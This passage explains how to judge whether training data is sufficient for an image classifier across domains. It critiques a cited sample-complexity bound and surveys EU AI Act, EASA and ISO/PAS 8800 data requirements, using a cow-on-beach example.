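With a small budget, it is better to collect pictures in the proportions expected in use than to cover each setting equally, but this reverses as the budget grows. With five pictures, the best plan for average accuracy leaves out beaches altogether. But robust error depends on the worst condition, so this plan fails completely if Q includes beaches. Engineers who match the proportions expected in use may therefore collect too few pictures of the condition that determines whether the classifier is robust.

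### A formula for images per domain

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, tries to calculate how many images each source, or domain, should contribute. Suppose there are M domains, such as farms, with an average of N images each. Zheng compares the trained classifier's error with that of the best possible rule for each domain, and gives an upper limit on the average difference in the training data:

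average difference ≤ √(u/(M × N)) + v/N

The number u grows as we accept less risk of an unlucky sample, and v grows with the complexity of the classifier. The first term depends on the total number of images, so more farms can make up for fewer images from each. The second depends only on the number per farm. If we want the difference to be at most ε, Zheng's criterion is

N ≥ u/(2ε²M) + v/ε

As M grows, the first part shrinks towards zero but v/ε stays the same, so the number of images per domain never falls below v/ε. The table uses Zheng's illustrative values of u = 18.4, v = 5 and ε = 0.1. Zheng drops a positive term to reach the short criterion, so the last column gives the number that would actually bring the upper limit down to 0.1.

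| Domains | Images per domain, Zheng's criterion | Images per domain for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,941 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 |

The minimum of 50 images comes from this particular formula. A different proof might need fewer, so the result does not show that a farm contributing ten pictures is useless. Zheng also gives a standard bound with no such minimum. It depends only on the total number of images and would allow one image from each of many domains, but Zheng considers it a poor guide to how much data each domain needs.

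The proof also seems to contain an error. One step assumes that a single classifier trained on all the domains together has an average training error no higher than that of separate classifiers, each the best fit for its own domain. In general, the single classifier's error is at least as high. For example, if bison are labelled as cows on one farm but not on another, separate classifiers can fit the labels from both farms, but a single one can't. The step works if the same rule is best in every domain, but Zheng set out to avoid that assumption. Zheng reports no experiments, so the falling numbers in the table are at most a plausible pattern.

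Even with a sound proof, the formula would not settle whether a classifier works in new places. Zheng gives a second limit for the error in the target domains, which adds this term:

2.83 × average distance between the training domains and the target domains

The main part of the distance compares the distributions of labelled images and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 0.83, when they do not overlap. If all the training images show pastures and all the target images show beaches, the term is at least 2.35. The quantity it is supposed to limit cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The term falls below 0.05 only if the distance is less than about 0.018, which would require the target images to be almost the same as the training images.

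The distance depends on images from the target domains and their labels, so nobody can calculate it before collecting them. Zheng accepts that nothing can be done about this term during training. Adding farms or pictures shrinks the other terms towards zero but does not reduce this one, unless the new farms happen to resemble the places where people will use the classifier.

### What laws and standards require

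Regulators face the same difficulty, and three prominent documents address it without specifying a number of images. Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting in which people will use the system. Developers must themselves assess how much data they need and identify any gaps.

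These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 10 does not apply directly to AI in most aircraft and cars, which have their own EU safety laws.

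The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning for aircraft in 2024. Applicants have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that their data are complete and representative for that domain. EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises, which is stricter than Article 10. But if a bound assumes that the data in training and in use follow the same distribution, its validity depends on how well the training data represent the operational design domain. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications based on this work.

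ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 by the International Organization for Standardization, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive requirements for their datasets from the vehicle's safety requirements, analyse how faults in the data could cause danger, and support their conclusion with a structured safety argument. As in the other two documents, the right amount of data depends on the system and its setting.

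Declaring an operating domain makes Q explicit, which the definition of sufficient data requires. It also gives an examiner a specific claim to challenge. For example, if the declared domain for a cow classifier includes coasts but the dataset has no beach pictures, anyone can see that the dataset doesn't cover part of the domain.

However, it is hard to show that a test set represents the domain in detail. Suppose developers describe the domain using ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, fog and sand, which make 1,024 combinations. By the 3/n rule, to show that the error is at most about 3% in each combination, the network must make no mistakes on 100 test images per combination, or 102,400 in total. Developers will usually have to argue that some combinations do not need separate tests, and that argument depends on how the network generalises.

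The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Nobody would have listed a watermark on cartons or a camera's compression settings before researchers discovered that networks respond to them. Even if a dataset covers every listed condition, the network may not have learned the right features from it, so showing that it did requires evidence beyond documents about the data.

Monitoring after release can supply some of that evidence, because the images come from actual use. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 also include checks during operation. Monitoring can reveal conditions that developers left out of the declared domain, and it provides labelled images for the next round of training.

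How soon people discover a problem with a classifier in use depends on how they choose which images to check. If a classifier labels 50,000 cow pictures a day and 0.05% show a cow off grass, there are 25 such pictures a day. Staff who check 200 randomly chosen pictures a day will see one about every ten days. They would find them sooner by checking the pictures the classifier labels with the lowest confidence, unless it is confidently wrong about cows off grass. Until someone checks a mislabelled picture, the errors continue to affect users.
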